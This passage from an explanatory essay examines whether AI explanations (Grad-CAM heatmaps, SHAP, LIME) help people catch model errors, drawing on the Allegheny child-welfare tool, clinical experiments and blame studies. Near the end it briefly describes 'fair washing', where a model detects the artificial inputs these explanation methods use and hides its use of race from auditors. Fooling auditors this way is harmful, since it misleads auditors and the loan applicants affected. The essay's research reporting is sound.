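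Critics question what this accuracy measures. On its web page, the county says the score estimates the likelihood of "harm", but the model predicts court-ordered removal. Harm can go unnoticed, and a court can remove a child unnecessarily. One screener pointed out that involving the agency raises the risk of removal, since only the agency can remove children. The pneumonia records had a similar problem, because the hospitals' treatment had shaped the outcomes. If investigators have treated poor families more harshly, the tool may learn to predict that harsher treatment, and later removals would make its predictions look correct.

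Critics also object to using records of people's contact with public services. A supervisor complained that past use of public assistance could raise a family's score even though it did not show that a child was in danger. The county removed welfare records from the model in November 2018, but kept behavioural health and criminal justice records. According to *Incident 502*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, the American Civil Liberties Union found higher scores for households with disabled residents and higher investigation rates for Black families.

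Oregon stopped using a child-welfare algorithm and California abandoned plans for one, partly over concerns about race. Allegheny has kept its tool, and *AI Mismatches* (2025) describes a second risk model there, Hello Baby, which the county introduced to offer early help to families in need. The county's web page and a 2026 article by Rittenhouse and colleagues both describe it as in use.

### Who can justify an investigation?

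A screener can usually justify a recommendation to a supervisor by describing the allegation and the family's circumstances. This is difficult when the allegation is minor but the score is high. The screener can say that the tool flagged the family, but neither the screener nor the supervisor knows why. The evaluations may justify the county's use of the tool, but they do not show that this family needs a visit.

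The investigators who handle the case next do not see the score at all. One supervisor said that some of them complained about being sent to families who seemed to need no investigation. The supervisor had sometimes approved these visits against their own judgement, and could not easily explain this to colleagues who had never seen the score. Several workers wanted the tool to help them justify decisions to the people affected.

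The investigator must then explain the visit to the parents, but can tell them only about the allegation. If the county would have dismissed that allegation without the high score, this explanation is true but incomplete. The parents may correct the caller's story without learning that old records, perhaps about a relative who no longer lives with them, contributed to the decision to investigate.

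An advantage of keeping the score from investigators is that they are less likely to look for evidence that confirms it. A removal then has to be based on what they find in the home, which matters because a court should order one only if there are immediate and unresolved dangers to the child. But a judge cannot learn from those findings whether the county had good reason to investigate.

A list of the main factors would make screeners more answerable, but it would not always justify following the score. Suppose the tool accurately reported that a family scored 19 mainly because three adults in the report had criminal records. The screener could check whether those adults lived with the child. If none did, the explanation would be a reason to override the score.

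The county also requires workers to write down their reasons for leaving a high-risk family alone, but not for following the flag. It could require a short reason in both cases, based on the family's circumstances and not just the score. This would add to work that staff already dislike, but supervisors could see which investigations had no justification apart from the score.

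## Heatmaps on chest X-rays: do explanations help clinicians catch a wrong AI?

The Allegheny screeners wanted to see what lay behind a score. Software that reads medical images often provides something similar, a heatmap that colours the parts of the image that most influenced the output. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the US Food and Drug Administration asks developers to make a model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it. This guidance rests on the assumption that clinicians will stop following a model's advice when they see that its logic is faulty. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at Michigan tested that assumption in an experiment published in JAMA in 2023.

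### How a heatmap is made

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced one of the most widely used heatmap methods. It works on convolutional neural networks, which pass an image through layers of small filters. Each filter responds to a pattern, such as an edge or a texture, and produces a grid of numbers, called a feature map, that shows how strongly the pattern appears in each part of the image. Grad-CAM uses the feature maps from the last of these layers, where the patterns are most complex but each number still corresponds to a place in the image.

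Suppose the output to be explained is the model's score for pneumonia, y. For each number in feature map k, Grad-CAM calculates the gradient, which is how much y would change if that number rose slightly. Averaging the gradients over all Z positions in the map gives the map's weight:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

Here Aᵏᵢⱼ is the number in row i and column j of map k. Grad-CAM then multiplies each map by its weight, adds the maps together and replaces negative totals with zero, an operation called ReLU:

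heatmap = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ Aᵏ)

In an invented example, one filter responds to cloudy texture and has a weight of 0.5, while another responds to sharp bone edges and has a weight of −0.2. A square over the lower lung has values of 4 and 1 for these filters, so its total is 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.8 and it appears bright. A square over a rib has values of 0 and 3, so its total is 0.5 × 0 − 0.2 × 3 = −0.6, which becomes zero, and the square stays blank.

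In two of the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the heatmap's grid was only 14 by 14. The software enlarges it to the size of the image, smooths the transitions and lays the colours on top, so the heatmap looks more detailed than it is.

A bright region means, roughly, that patterns there raised the score. It doesn't identify those patterns or show that the disease is there. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a highlighted kidney. The doctor recognises the kidney but cannot tell whether the model detected it or responded to something else in the same place. Grad-CAM also hides evidence against the diagnosis, because ReLU removes it. An area of clear lung that lowered the pneumonia score would look the same as an area that had no effect.

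### An experiment with deliberately biased models

Jabbour and colleagues recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. According to The Hospitalist, each participant read nine vignettes about patients with acute respiratory failure, which included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, participants judged separately whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause.

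Two vignettes came without AI, to measure the clinicians' unaided accuracy. Six came with a model's predictions, and one with advice from an imaginary colleague. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heatmaps with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

Some predictions came from a standard model and others from models the team had deliberately biased. One biased model rated pneumonia as likely whenever the patient was 80 or older. The team had trained it to predict age, so its heatmaps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, well away from the lungs.

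Unaided, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The table shows how far their accuracy rose or fell from there, in percentage points.

| Model | Prediction alone | Prediction with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Biased predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy from about 73% to about 64% with heatmaps and 62% without. The heatmaps therefore prevented about a fifth of the loss, and HealthDay reports that even this difference was not statistically significant. The experiment rules out anything close to full protection, but not a small protective effect.

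The biased models mainly led clinicians to diagnose diseases that patients did not have, which lowered the clinicians' specificity (the share of patients without a disease whom they correctly cleared). The heatmaps did little to prevent these errors.

### Were the heatmaps too crude?

The researchers acknowledged that a web survey differs from working on a ward and that their participants were younger than average. Participants were the clinicians who decide on treatment, and other specialists might have understood the heatmaps better. According to Healthcare Dive, nearly 67% of participants did not know that a model could be systematically biased.

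A patch of colour is arguably a crude way to show a doctor that a model is relying on age. The researchers suggested that text might work better, although clinicians did best with no explanation at all in a 2026 experiment described in HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*. But these heatmaps were unusually easy to fault. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected participants to notice the problem, because the highlights lay entirely on areas unrelated to the disease.

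A sharper heatmap would have shown the same bones more precisely, but the clinician would still have had to realise that bone density indicates age, that the model was scoring age, and that its prediction was weak evidence about the patient's lungs. Clinicians who did not know that models could be biased had little reason to think this through.

### Scrambling the model

The biased model's heatmaps correctly showed what it was using, but other heatmaps may depend very little on the model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested for this by replacing a network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and making new heatmaps at each stage. A network with random weights cannot recognise anything, so a heatmap that explained the original network should change.

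Grad-CAM maps and maps of the plain gradient for each pixel changed. Guided Backpropagation maps barely changed, even when nothing the model had learned remained. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation maps together to add fine detail, failed in the same way, so its maps were sharper than Grad-CAM's but less faithful to the model.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels on the training images and trained a new network on them. The network memorised the false labels but could only guess at new images. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit. If a heatmap looked the same after a network was trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses, it could not be explaining how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

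The failing methods produced maps much like those from an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without a trained model. The outline of a bird looks like a sensible reason for the answer "bird", so viewers may accept it. Adebayo and colleagues warn that people cannot judge these maps by eye.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes part of this result, reporting that the outcome depends on the images and the task. When each image contained two objects and only one determined the label, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object for a trained network and produced a visibly different map for a random one. Failing the original test is therefore weaker evidence against a method than it first seemed. Passing is also weak evidence in a method's favour, because a map can change with the model and still misrepresent it.

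### Agreement with experts is not faithfulness

Researchers also assess heatmaps by comparing them with areas that experts have marked. Ridley's *Solving the 'black box'* reports that a team led by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School compared seven heatmap methods with radiologists at locating ten conditions on chest X-rays. All seven did worse than the radiologists. But a heatmap that misses the diseased area may accurately show that the model used something else, like the bones in Jabbour's experiment.

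da Silva (2026), in *Explainability Methods for AI-Assisted Diagnosis of Lymph Node Metastases in Digital Pathology*, measured the two qualities separately. The study applied several explanation methods to networks that detect breast cancer in small images of lymph node tissue. To measure agreement, da Silva divided the area that both the map and the pathologists had marked by the area that either had marked. To measure faithfulness, he blanked out the pixels that each method ranked as most important and recorded how far the model's cancer score fell.

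The methods ranked differently on the two measures. Grad-CAM++, a refinement of Grad-CAM, agreed best with the pathologists, scoring 0.52 out of 1 on the most accurate network, while the original Grad-CAM scored 0.38. For two marked areas of the same size, a score of 0.52 means that about two-thirds of each overlaps the other. SHAP scored 0.46 for agreement but was the most faithful.

The tool whose maps would look most sensible to a pathologist was not the one that best reflected the model. Da Silva recommends Grad-CAM++ for busy clinics and SHAP for research that needs maximum faithfulness, but a clinician who wants to catch the model's mistakes also seems to need the more faithful tool. The study cannot show how well the tools would help with that, because da Silva measured agreement only on cancer images that the model had classified correctly. It also used only one dataset, and no pathologists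 made diagnoses with the maps.

### The "false hope" argument

Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues argued in 2021 that current explanation methods offer false hope to clinicians deciding about individual patients. As Rudin also argues, a post hoc explanation may be wrong for the case at hand. Clinicians usually can't check it independently, so they judge it by whether it seems sensible. Even an accurate explanation would not justify accepting the output. Ghassemi and colleagues think explanations can still help people examine a model's behaviour across many cases.

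Abgrall, Holder and colleagues (2024), in *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?*, describe how researchers used heatmaps and other methods to investigate models that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays. Some models relied on shortcuts, such as the letter "R" that marks the right side of the image. Investigators who see the "R" highlighted on many images have good reason to suspect a fault, but a doctor who sees it highlighted once may dismiss it as an oddity.

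Cinà and colleagues reply that the argument applies mostly to images, where a single pixel has no meaning on its own. If an explanation of a prediction from medical records singles out a patient's glucose level, the doctor can consider whether it matters. This is a fair defence of explanations in general, but the argument still largely applies to X-rays. Cinà and colleagues add that individual doctors can report strange explanations to whoever monitors the model. Jabbour's results make this less promising, since many clinicians apparently did not recognise strange explanations.

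Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, make a broader defence. They argue that people rely on human experts' explanations even though these often fail to match how the experts reached their judgements. However, a doctor can question a colleague further but cannot question a heatmap. Hatherley and colleagues also argue that an imperfect explanation can help a doctor predict how the AI's output would change with different inputs, and therefore decide how much weight to give that output. They support their case with an experiment in which heatmaps made radiologists more accurate.

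### When heatmaps improved accuracy

Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) reported that experiment in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*. They asked 113 American radiologists to look for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays each, and asked workers at a Siemens factory to look for defects in pictures of 200 electronic products. Everyone saw a model's score for each image, and a randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap.

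| | Workers, score only | Workers, with heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Correct predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

Balanced accuracy averages how often people detected a real problem and how often they correctly cleared an image without one. Both groups of radiologists found 90.4% of the lesions, so the whole gain came from fewer false alarms. The figures imply that radiologists with heatmaps wrongly flagged about 23 of every 100 clear X-rays, compared with 32 for those without.

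Hatherley and colleagues quote the paper's conclusion that experts with explanations were more likely to follow correct predictions and to overrule wrong ones. With heatmaps, the radiologists did follow correct predictions more often, but they overruled wrong ones less often, a difference that may be due to chance. The factory workers did better at both, perhaps because they could compare a highlighted spot with a picture of a faultless product. A radiologist who looks at the highlighted area may still be unsure whether a faint shadow is a lesion.

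Heatmaps can therefore raise accuracy without helping anyone catch errors. In this experiment, they made radiologists about 10 points more likely to follow a correct prediction and 7 points less likely to overrule a wrong one. If those effects stayed the same for other models, heatmaps would improve overall accuracy whenever the model was right more than about 42% of the time, as any model worth using would be. But the harm would fall on the patients for whom the model was wrong, while other patients benefited.

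*Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024) gives another reason to value explanations that make people follow advice. In 2023, 50 radiologists and 75 less experienced participants looked for bleeding on 50 head CT scans. Each participant read every scan three times in separate sessions: without AI, with an AI prediction, and with a prediction plus annotations on the scan. The predictions were right for 80% of cases.

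Participants lost more accuracy by rejecting correct advice than by accepting wrong advice. Annotations reduced this underreliance, particularly for harder scans that showed bleeding. The Lancet Digital Health published the study in 2026. *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) reports that correct, annotated advice multiplied the odds of a right diagnosis by 1.84. For a reader who was right 80% of the time, that would raise accuracy to 88%. This comparison is between annotated advice and no AI, so it includes the benefit of the prediction itself. It also covers only correct advice, so it does not show whether annotations protect readers from the AI's errors.

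Underreliance seems to be common elsewhere in medicine. *Calibrating Reliance* describes simulations with more than 300 medical professionals, who ignored good advice more often than they followed bad advice. However, they gave their own answers before seeing the AI's, which may have made them reluctant to change their minds.

### Results from many experiments

Studies outside medicine had found the same pattern earlier. In 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues tested whether explanations helped people working with an AI outperform either alone. People did better with the AI's advice, but adding explanations did not improve their performance further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong.

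*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) offers a reason for this result. It reanalyses an experiment in which people judged whether a review was positive or negative, and finds that the explanations contained little useful information that people did not already have, because anyone who can read a review can see which words are favourable. In a second experiment, explanations reliably improved people's decisions about which hotel reviews were fake. People are poor at this task unaided, so showing them which words matter gave them information they lacked.

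*Beyond AI advice* (2026) combines data from several such experiments, covering 50,390 decisions by 1,423 people under 16 kinds of explanation. It compares explained advice with a procedure in which a person and an AI judge each case separately and a second person settles any disagreement. The procedure was more accurate in 11 of the 16 comparisons. For expert dermatologists, explanations did not improve on plain advice, while the procedure raised accuracy by 3 points. The procedure did worse on the fake hotel reviews, where unaided people were right only 51.1% of the time and a second opinion helped little.

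Research on medical images has similar findings, though much of it is weak. The 2026 review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rates only eight of the studies it assessed (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRIs. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction. It rose to 88.5% when they also saw a heatmap, but this further increase was not statistically significant.

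*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) notes that people working with AI often do worse than the AI alone. But in Senoner and colleagues' study, radiologists with heatmaps slightly outperformed the model, which had a balanced accuracy of 82.2%. Of the factory workers with heatmaps, 73.1% also outperformed the AI.

### Justifying a diagnosis with a heatmap

Hatherley and colleagues argue that explanations can help doctors justify their decisions even if the explanations do not justify the model's output, especially when combined with information about how developers built and tested the system. A heatmap can do this by leading a radiologist to a shadow they had overlooked. If the radiologist agrees that it is a lesion, the shadow justifies the diagnosis, and a colleague can check it without knowing anything about the model. The Duke nurses similarly searched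 a patient's chart for reasons before phoning the doctor.

The diagnosis can also still reflect the radiologist's own values. Senoner and colleagues' model alone found only 71.4% of lesions but raised few false alarms. The radiologists found 90.4% with or without heatmaps, but accepted more false alarms. Senoner and colleagues attribute this to caution, since missing a lesion is worse than suspecting one that isn't there. The heatmaps made the radiologists more willing to follow correct advice, but the radiologists still put finding lesions ahead of avoiding false alarms.

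If the radiologist sees nothing in the highlighted area, the heatmap shows them where to look again but gives them no reason to accept the prediction. A clinician who accepts it anyway may be worse off than one who saw no explanation. In Jabbour's experiment, clinicians who diagnosed pneumonia because of the biased model had been shown an image that highlighted the bones instead of the lungs. A hospital reviewing a real error of this kind could ask why the clinician ignored the warning in the highlighting, even though most clinicians in the experiment did not know models could be biased in this way.

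## The car-price experiment: do feature scores shift responsibility to the AI?

Heatmaps explain predictions about images, but when a model works from a table of facts, such as a loan application, explanation software usually gives each fact a score instead. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, tested how such scores affect users. They suspected that the scores make an AI system look competent and responsible for the result, so users check its advice less. Their participants judged used-car prices with a model's help, and about half also saw SHAP scores.

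### How SHAP divides up an output

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, which divides an output among the features in the way that Alice and Bob divided their taxi fare. It adds the features to the model's average output one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change that each one makes. For feature i in a model with n features, the score is:

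φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

S is any set of features that leaves out i, |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the expected output when only those features are known. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i. The second bracket is the change in expected output from adding feature i to S.

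Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model uses age and mileage to estimate the probability that a car is worth less than $15,000.

| Known about the car | Output |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.40 |
| Age only | 0.60 |
| Mileage only | 0.50 |
| Age and mileage | 0.90 |

If age comes first, it adds 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20. If it comes after mileage, it adds 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40. The score for age is the average, 0.30. Mileage adds 0.10 or 0.30, so its score is 0.20. The starting value of 0.40 and the two scores add up to the whole output, 0.40 + 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.90.

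Lundberg and Lee showed that only this division has all three of these properties: the scores add up to the output, a missing feature scores zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes to give that feature a larger effect. These properties make the division consistent, but it may not answer the user's question.

Most models cannot run with a feature missing. To calculate the output for "age only", SHAP fills in mileages from other cars and averages the results. Ideally these would be cars of the same age, but many versions treat the features as independent and use cars of any age. A 15-year-old car may then get the mileage of a new one, so the score partly reflects the model's output for cars that hardly exist. The number of feature combinations doubles with each added feature, passing a million at 20, so the software usually estimates the scores from a sample of them.

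### What the scores let a user claim

A dealer who sees these scores can say that, compared with the average car, this car's age raised the model's estimate by 0.30 and its mileage raised it by 0.20. However, the dealer cannot tell from the scores that the combination of age and mileage mattered. Age alone adds 0.20 and mileage alone adds 0.10, but together they add 0.50, and SHAP splits the extra 0.20 equally between them.

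The dealer also cannot tell from the scores what would happen if the car were a year older. Suppose an even simpler model uses only age, and its output is 0.40 on average and 0.70 for a 12-year-old car. The score for age is the difference, 0.30. One such model might give a 13-year-old car 0.75, while another might give it 0.65 because some very old cars are collectors' items. The 12-year-old car's age score could be 0.30 in both models.

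Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a general version of this point in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Their theorem covers SHAP and other methods whose scores add up to the difference between the model's output and an average or reference output, and which treat each feature separately when the model does. For models as flexible as ordinary neural networks, a user who has only these scores cannot count on doing better than guessing at random whether raising a feature would raise the output. The theorem rules out a guarantee that holds for every such model, so the scores may still be a good guide to a particular one. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures in tests on eight standard datasets.

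Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers took feature scores near zero to mean that certain eligibility rules had no effect on the survival results. The scores do not support that inference. Changing a feature and running the model again is a more reliable way to see its effect. Some Allegheny screeners did roughly this when they ran their tool with and without a particular relative.

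Nor do the scores justify the valuation. If the seller disputes it, the dealer needs other evidence, such as recent prices for similar cars.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which fits a linear formula to altered copies of a case and gives the most weight to the copies closest to the original. In the paper's illustration, a model predicts that a patient has flu. LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it, and the doctor can compare this list with what they know about flu. In a real test, a model that sorted online messages into "Christianity" and "atheism" was 94% accurate, but LIME showed that it relied on words like "Posting", which have nothing to do with religion. Ribeiro and colleagues accept that the formula may fit some cases badly, but point out that software can estimate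 the quality of the fit and show it to the user.

### Twelve cars and an unreliable model

Matschak and colleagues recruited 200 people online in March 2025. Participants judged whether each of 12 used cars was worth more or less than $15,000 and could change their answer after seeing the model's. One group of 102 also saw SHAP scores for a few features of each car, while the other 98 people saw no explanation. Nobody received feedback on their performance.

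The model had been 98% accurate in tests, but the researchers altered the data for some cars so that the model was right only half the time, no better than chance. They then counted how often participants switched from a correct answer to the model's wrong one (a wrong adoption) and from a wrong answer to the model's correct one (a right adoption). The average participant made 1.0 wrong adoptions and 0.6 right ones, so the advice made people slightly less accurate.

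After the last car, participants rated how transparent and competent the AI was and how far it was responsible for the result. The researchers used these ratings to fit a statistical model of the steps between seeing an explanation and adopting wrong advice:

| Step | Coefficient | p |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing SHAP scores → perceived transparency | 0.192 | 0.006 |
| Perceived transparency → trust in the AI's competence | 0.796 | < 0.001 |
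| Perceived transparency → responsibility assigned to the AI | 0.664 | < 0.001 |
| Trust → wrong adoptions | 0.265 | 0.019 |
| Responsibility assigned to the AI → wrong adoptions | 0.327 | < 0.001 |
| Perceived transparency → wrong adoptions, directly | −0.255 | 0.045 |

The strength of each indirect route from perceived transparency to wrong adoptions is the product of the coefficients along it. The route through trust has a strength of 0.211, and the route through responsibility 0.217. Adding both to the direct effect of −0.255 gives a positive overall association of 0.173.

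Matschak and colleagues conclude that transparency helps people reject bad advice but also makes them trust the AI more and hand responsibility to it. They draw on earlier research in which people checked information more carefully when they expected to have to defend their judgement. Someone who thinks the AI is responsible has less reason to check.

The researchers also report a paradox, because none of the separate steps leading to right adoptions was statistically significant. But the overall association between transparency and right adoptions was 0.174, almost the same as for wrong ones. A simpler reading is that people who found the AI transparent followed it more often, whether it was right or wrong. Bansal and colleagues' experiments had shown a similar pattern.

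### Only the SHAP scores were random

The researchers randomly assigned who saw SHAP scores, but they did not manipulate trust or responsibility, which they measured after all 12 decisions. A participant who had changed several answers to match the AI's could then truthfully agree with the questionnaire statement that the outcome was "largely due to the AI's estimation". In that case, following the advice would have raised the participant's rating of the AI's responsibility, rather than the reverse. The researchers tested a statistical model in which trust and responsibility influenced each other, but they do not report one in which adopting the advice influenced responsibility. General enthusiasm for AI could also have led some people both to rate the system highly and to follow its advice.

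Comparing the randomly assigned groups is a cleaner test, but it found only weak associations. Seeing SHAP scores had a correlation of 0.100 with the responsibility people assigned to the AI, 0.097 with trust and 0.105 with wrong adoptions. None of these is statistically significant, since with 200 people a correlation has to reach about 0.14. The correlations correspond to about 1.1 wrong adoptions per person among those who saw SHAP scores, versus 0.85 among those who did not, and to a rating of the AI's responsibility about a third of a point higher on a seven-point scale. These differences may be due to chance, but the experiment was too small to rule out real effects of that size.

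The helpful direct effect of transparency is also uncertain. By itself, perceived transparency had a weak positive correlation with wrong adoptions (0.139). The relationship became negative only after the researchers adjusted for trust and responsibility, which were both closely correlated with transparency. When variables are this closely correlated, small changes in the data can change the estimates a lot.

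In the experiment, SHAP scores made the AI seem more transparent, and people who assigned it more responsibility also adopted more of its wrong answers. The experiment did not prove that SHAP scores shift responsibility to the AI or that such a shift causes mistakes. To test whether the shift causes mistakes, researchers would have to change people's responsibility directly, for example by telling a random half of them that they must defend their answers, or by limiting how much choice they have.

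The questionnaire also measured something different from accountability. Another of its statements was that the AI "should get credit for most of what was accomplished". A participant could agree because the AI had supplied most of the answers, and still accept the blame for a bad answer. Nobody in the experiment had to answer to a customer or manager for a wrong price.

### Do explanations draw blame away from people?

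Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022) had argued in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* that explanations could change whom the public holds responsible. People blame others partly for the reasons behind their actions, so a system that gives reasons for its output can look like a blameworthy agent that acted on them. Explanations may also make a system seem more capable, and people tend to assign more blame to those who could have prevented a harm.

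Lima and colleagues also worry that the people affected by a decision could be blamed for it. Counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have changed the outcome, can make it seem that a rejected applicant was in control. But an applicant who learns that they lacked collateral for a loan may have no way of getting any. Developers choose what an explanation includes, so they could use it to draw attention away from their own decisions. Lima and colleagues prefer interpretable models because these keep the developers' role visible, and they also want binding regulation.

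Their argument is mainly about systems that in effect make the decision. With decision support, people can also blame the person who accepted the advice. The argument is also a testable prediction about how people react.

*Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) reports three studies with a total of 1,153 participants. In the first, 209 Americans read about Taylor, whom an AI system had rejected for a job as a software developer. Depending on the version, the system gave no explanation, or explained that it had rejected her because she lacked experience or because she was a woman. Participants then rated how much blame the AI, its developer and the company using it deserved.

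The ordinary explanation did not significantly change how much participants blamed the AI, the developer or the company. The sexist explanation increased blame for the developer and the company, but not for the AI. In the second study, a hospital's AI wrongly classed a woman with heart attack symptoms as non-critical. The sexist explanation again increased blame most clearly for the developer. Participants blamed the hospital more if the woman died.

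These results count against the prediction that an explanation makes the machine a scapegoat. When the explanation revealed a bad reason, participants held people responsible for it. But they were reading short stories about an organisation, and the explanations were plain sentences they had no reason to doubt. A table of SHAP scores in which "career break" counts against an applicant might not have the same effect, because the reader must first realise that career breaks are more common among women. Lima and colleagues also mention an early study in which people blamed a machine's users less when the machine explained its mistake, so the evidence is mixed.

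Other experiments suggest that working with an AI does not readily reduce the responsibility assigned to people. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) reports that, in a study of 302 people on discrimination in processing bank loans, participants rated their own responsibility at 47.8 out of 100 when their teammate was an AI and 40.8 when it was a person. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), participants judged people who had followed advice to act selfishly. They assigned most of the responsibility to the decision-maker, and slightly more when the advice came from an AI. On a scale where 50 meant equal responsibility and higher scores put more on the adviser, human advisers scored 37.8 and AI advisers 35.7.

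These comparisons make it seem less likely that a loan officer could escape blame by pointing to the software. They do not directly contradict Matschak and colleagues, because neither comparison varied the explanations.

### Whose decision it feels like

Explanations might still change whether a decision feels like the user's own. In *The Transparency Paradox*, Margondai, Willox and colleagues (2026) gave 557 business students workplace scenarios, such as hiring someone or choosing a supplier, each with an AI recommendation. Half saw a brief recommendation, and half saw one with six to eight bullet points of reasons. The students then rated statements such as "I would feel this decision is MY decision" and "This decision reflects my values".

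Students who saw the detailed reasons gave lower ratings, averaging 3.73 out of 5 compared with 3.84. The difference was statistically significant in two of the six scenarios with reported tests. In a final questionnaire, the two groups did not differ significantly in how responsible they felt. The effect is small, and students were rating how they would feel about an imagined decision. Students who scored high on openness to experience showed the opposite pattern, but the researchers compared many subgroups, and some such differences will appear by chance.

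Margondai and colleagues suggest that a long list of reasons makes it seem that the AI has already done the analysis and the person only has to approve it. This fits what Wei and colleagues found in everyday tasks, where people disowned work they had only approved.

Research on consumers suggests the opposite. *Transparency Matters* (Malodia, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 1,080 people in total, that used scenarios about product and content recommendations. More detailed explanations made people more willing to follow a recommendation, mainly through greater trust and psychological ownership. The effect was stronger for content than for products, and when the explanation described the process behind the recommendation. The researchers varied the explanations and the setting but only measured ownership, so, like the responsibility ratings in the car-price experiment,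 it may not be what caused people to follow the advice.

The two findings are compatible because felt ownership has several sources. An explanation can add to a person's knowledge of a choice while reducing the effort they put into it. Knowledge may matter more to someone choosing what to watch, and effort may matter more to a manager whose job is to weigh candidates. To help a manager feel ownership, a designer might therefore do better to ask for the manager's own reasons first, as ONCOCIN did with doctors' treatment plans, than to add more bullet points.

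Neither study shows whether the decision was attributable to the user. A student can read eight plausible bullet points and feel that a choice reflects their values, even though the list leaves out the one value they would have rejected.

### When explanation methods disagree

A user's sense of understanding may also depend on which explanation method the software uses. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, and 21 said they had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. One recalled a loan refusal where the first method listed bankruptcy as a factor in favour of refusing and the second listed it as a factor against. The data scientist was willing to trust the prediction with the first explanation but not with the second.

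The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on four datasets. One of their measures is the share of the most important features that two methods have in common:

feature agreement = number of shared features in the two top-k lists / k

If two lists of five share four features, the agreement is 0.8. This measure can overstate agreement when the data have few features. The COMPAS data that Krishna and colleagues used have only seven, so any two lists of five share at least three, and the agreement cannot fall below 0.6. A stricter measure counts only shared features that appear in the same position. On news articles, where every word is a feature, most pairs of methods scored below 0.1 on this stricter measure.

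LIME and SHAP did agree on photographs, ranking the regions very similarly (a correlation of 0.90), but two other methods that score individual pixels had almost no correlation with each other (0.001).

Two methods can give the same feature opposite scores and both be correct, because they measure different things. In the model that gives a 12-year-old car 0.70 and a 13-year-old car 0.65, SHAP gives age a positive score because the output is above average. A method that measures the slope at that point could give age a negative score because the output falls as age increases. A user who sees only a list of factors is unlikely to know what the scores measure.

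Experts had no settled way of choosing between explanation methods either. Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of explanations for the same prediction to 25 researchers and practitioners and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more, to a degree that developers can adjust. This would spare users some confusion. However, two methods can agree and both mislead, and a hospital or bank might take consistency as evidence that the explanations are faithful.

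Developers can also manipulate explanations. Krishna and colleagues cite research showing that LIME and SHAP are vulnerable to "fair washing", in which a biased model is made to appear fair. Both methods test a model on artificial inputs, so a developer could build a model that detects those inputs and uses race only for real applicants. The explanations would hide the use of race from an auditor, and a loan officer who repeated them would unknowingly mislead applicants.

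### How intensive-care staff took the disagreement

*The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* reports what clinicians thought of such conflicts. The 2026 study interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive-care units. They looked at a prototype that predicts patient deterioration up to eight hours ahead. Two different methods each listed the three main factors behind each alert. For one patient, the first method's top factor was the vital sign that had triggered the alarm, but none of the second method's factors matched it. For another patient, both methods listed the right vital sign but ranked it differently.

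The disagreement did not bother the clinicians much as long as the alert was accurate. They would examine the patient anyway, and one senior nurse said she would take an alert seriously even if the explanation was "not that great". Several thought that different evidence could lead to the same clinical decision. They considered explanations most useful for junior staff, for complicated cases and when a team is still getting to know a system.

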